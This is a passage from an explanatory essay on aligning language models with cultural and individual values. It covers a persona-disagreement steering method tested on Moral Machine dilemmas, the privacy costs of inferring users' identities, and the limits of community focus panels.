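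Noise also can't correct an exaggerated group average. If a vector makes a group 2 points too religious and the noise averages zero, the group's members will vary more but still be about 2 points too religious on average. The overall scores can't show whether the right simulated people hold the right views, because the scores would stay the same if those people swapped answers.

### Steering by disagreement

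The method in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* uses disagreement within a country to decide how far to steer. The researchers tested it on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world chose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. For each of 20 countries, the method has six steps:

1. The researchers write four personas from World Values Survey averages: a young adult, a middle-aged adult, an older adult and the country as a whole.
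2. The model reads a dilemma once with each persona and once without any. Each time, the software records how strongly the model prefers one option.
3. The software moves the model's preference toward the average of the four personas.
4. It tries small random adjustments around that point. An adjustment that moves the result away from one persona loses more points than it gains by moving equally close to another.
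5. It repeats the search with new random adjustments. The more the two results differ, the less of the adjustment it keeps.
6. After 50 dilemmas, it starts to mix in a running average of its earlier results for the country.

The idea behind this comes from a simple formula. If the personas are noisy estimates of the country's true preference, the best share of the step toward their average is

γ = Δ² / (Δ² + τ²/*N*)

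where Δ is the distance from the unsteered model to the true preference, τ² is the variance among the personas and *N* is their number. With four personas and a distance of 2, the model should take 80 percent of the step if the variance is 4, but only 50 percent if it is 16. Nobody knows the true preference in advance, so the software can't use the formula directly. Steps 4 and 5 are a practical substitute.

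The table shows results for Microsoft's Phi-4. The error is the distance between the model's preferences and those of real people in each country, averaged over the 20 countries.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0.454 |
| Country's average values in the prompt | 0.452 |
| Fixed country vector | 0.430 |
| Average of six demographic personas | 0.364 |
| Steering by disagreement | 0.346 |

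The new method's error was about 20 percent lower than the fixed vector's. The researchers tried the vector at only one layer and strength, and they note that a wider search might have improved its results. Averaging six personas brought most of the same benefit.

Disagreement itself contributed almost nothing to the improvement. Removing the adjustment in steps 4 and 5 slightly reduced the error in all seven models tested. Most of the improvement came from averaging the personas and from keeping a running average of earlier results.

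The running average raises a new problem because it gives a country one general tendency and applies it to very different choices. It combined dilemmas about age, gender, fitness and the number of lives, and by the last of the 310 dilemmas it determined 93 percent of each decision. Averaging in this way can lower the error partly because less extreme answers score better on the measure.

The gains also depended little on matching the personas to the right country. When the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B personas from another country chosen at random, the error rose only from 0.356 to 0.357. For a larger Qwen model, it rose from 0.395 to 0.412. The correct personas did better in only 11 or 12 of the 20 countries.

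A panel like this can only reflect the disagreements its designers include. The descriptions of the four American personas differed only in national pride and strictness on contested moral issues. In Dara's region, a panel divided by age would miss the split between men and women. By the method's own scoring, at least one persona lost out in just over half of the dilemmas on the two Qwen models. The researchers suggest it would be safer to treat disagreement as a reason for the system to decline to answer or refer the decision to a person.

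### What users say about themselves

The same researchers write that their method must never infer a person's values from nationality, and that a system should prefer the values a user has stated. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies this kind of personalization as steerable pluralism too, because the model still responds from a particular perspective. But here the user supplies the perspective, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a label.

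The value personas offer some support for this approach, because adding nationality to the descriptions of people's values made only a modest difference. But the researchers tested the method's predictions for populations, and they caution that it may not predict individuals accurately.

Better evidence about individuals comes from a 2024 study in which Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a model. The model predicted participants' answers to a standard social survey 85 percent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups than when it had only demographic descriptions. By contrast, when models were given simulated conversations about careers and investments, their answers moved away from the group's center but did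 not match the individual better. Even a long conversation may not contain the relevant information about a person that a model needs.

Collecting this information reduces users' privacy. A country label reveals little about a user, while a two-hour interview may cover religion, illness, politics and family conflicts. Someone who wants a recipe shouldn't have to share any of this to avoid a stereotyped one. A developer could ask only for what the task requires, such as which ingredients the user can buy, and delete the answer afterward. A user who wants advice about a divorce may reasonably choose to share much more.

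Guessing a user's identity from names, dialect or the topics they raise avoids having to ask them, but it still raises the privacy problem. European data protection law gives special protection to information about religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. In a 2022 case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the European Union's highest court held that this protection can also cover data from which others could infer such facts.

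The guesses will often be wrong, especially for small groups. Suppose 100 of a service's 2,000 users belong to a group, and the software correctly identifies 90 of them but also misclassifies 5 percent of the other 1,900. It then treats 185 people as members, and 95 of them aren't. The members it finds will tend to be those who show the expected signs, so data from them will make the group look more typical than it is. Users who never see the guesses can't easily correct them.

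Asking people directly also has limits. Many will say little, and the model will then fall back on its defaults or on whatever group it has inferred. If it adapts fully to what they say, it may repeat their opinions back to them. Dara might describe herself as a dutiful daughter because she hasn't heard the reasons other women gave for keeping their land. The model can respect her account of her values and still mention those reasons.

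### Asking members of the group

Developers could also involve members of a group in designing and testing the output. In 2023, Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues held focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities questioned a chatbot about disability and discussed its replies. The participants rarely found the replies openly offensive, but they recognized subtler stereotypes from their own lives and the media, such as disabled people as an inspiration to others or as needing rescue by someone without a disability. A filter that looks for insults would probably miss these stereotypes.

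Members can also settle questions of fact that outsiders get wrong, such as whether a boy in Egypt today would be likely to fly a kite covered in hieroglyphs. But a panel is a poor substitute for a survey for estimating how many people hold a view. If 10 percent of a group hold an opinion, a random panel of ten members has a 35 percent chance of including no one who holds it.

The choice of panel members can determine the result. In Dara's region, where 70 percent of men and 40 percent of women support the custom, a panel of eight men and two women would show 64 percent support on average, compared with 55 percent for a panel with equal numbers of men and women.

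Choosing members also raises the question of who can speak for whom, which Crenshaw discusses in another case. A court refused to let a Black woman represent all the women at a helicopter company because she had claimed discrimination as a Black woman. Crenshaw replies that a white woman who complains on behalf of "women" may be no better placed to represent them all. Her claim seems more inclusive only because she doesn't mention her race. Similarly, a panelist who speaks simply as "a person from Turkey" may seem more representative than one who speaks as a Kurdish woman from Turkey, although both speak from a particular position.

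Limiting people to their own subgroup can be unfair too. In the other case, two Black women sued a pharmaceutical company on behalf of all its Black employees. The court found extensive racial discrimination at the plant but compensated only the Black women, because it thought their interests conflicted with those of Black men. A developer who let panelists comment only on people exactly like themselves would likewise struggle to address problems that affect the whole group.

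Participation also can't establish that a majority's view should decide what the model does. If six of ten panelists approve a steered character and four want the company to drop it, the company faces the same question of consent it faced with the village council.
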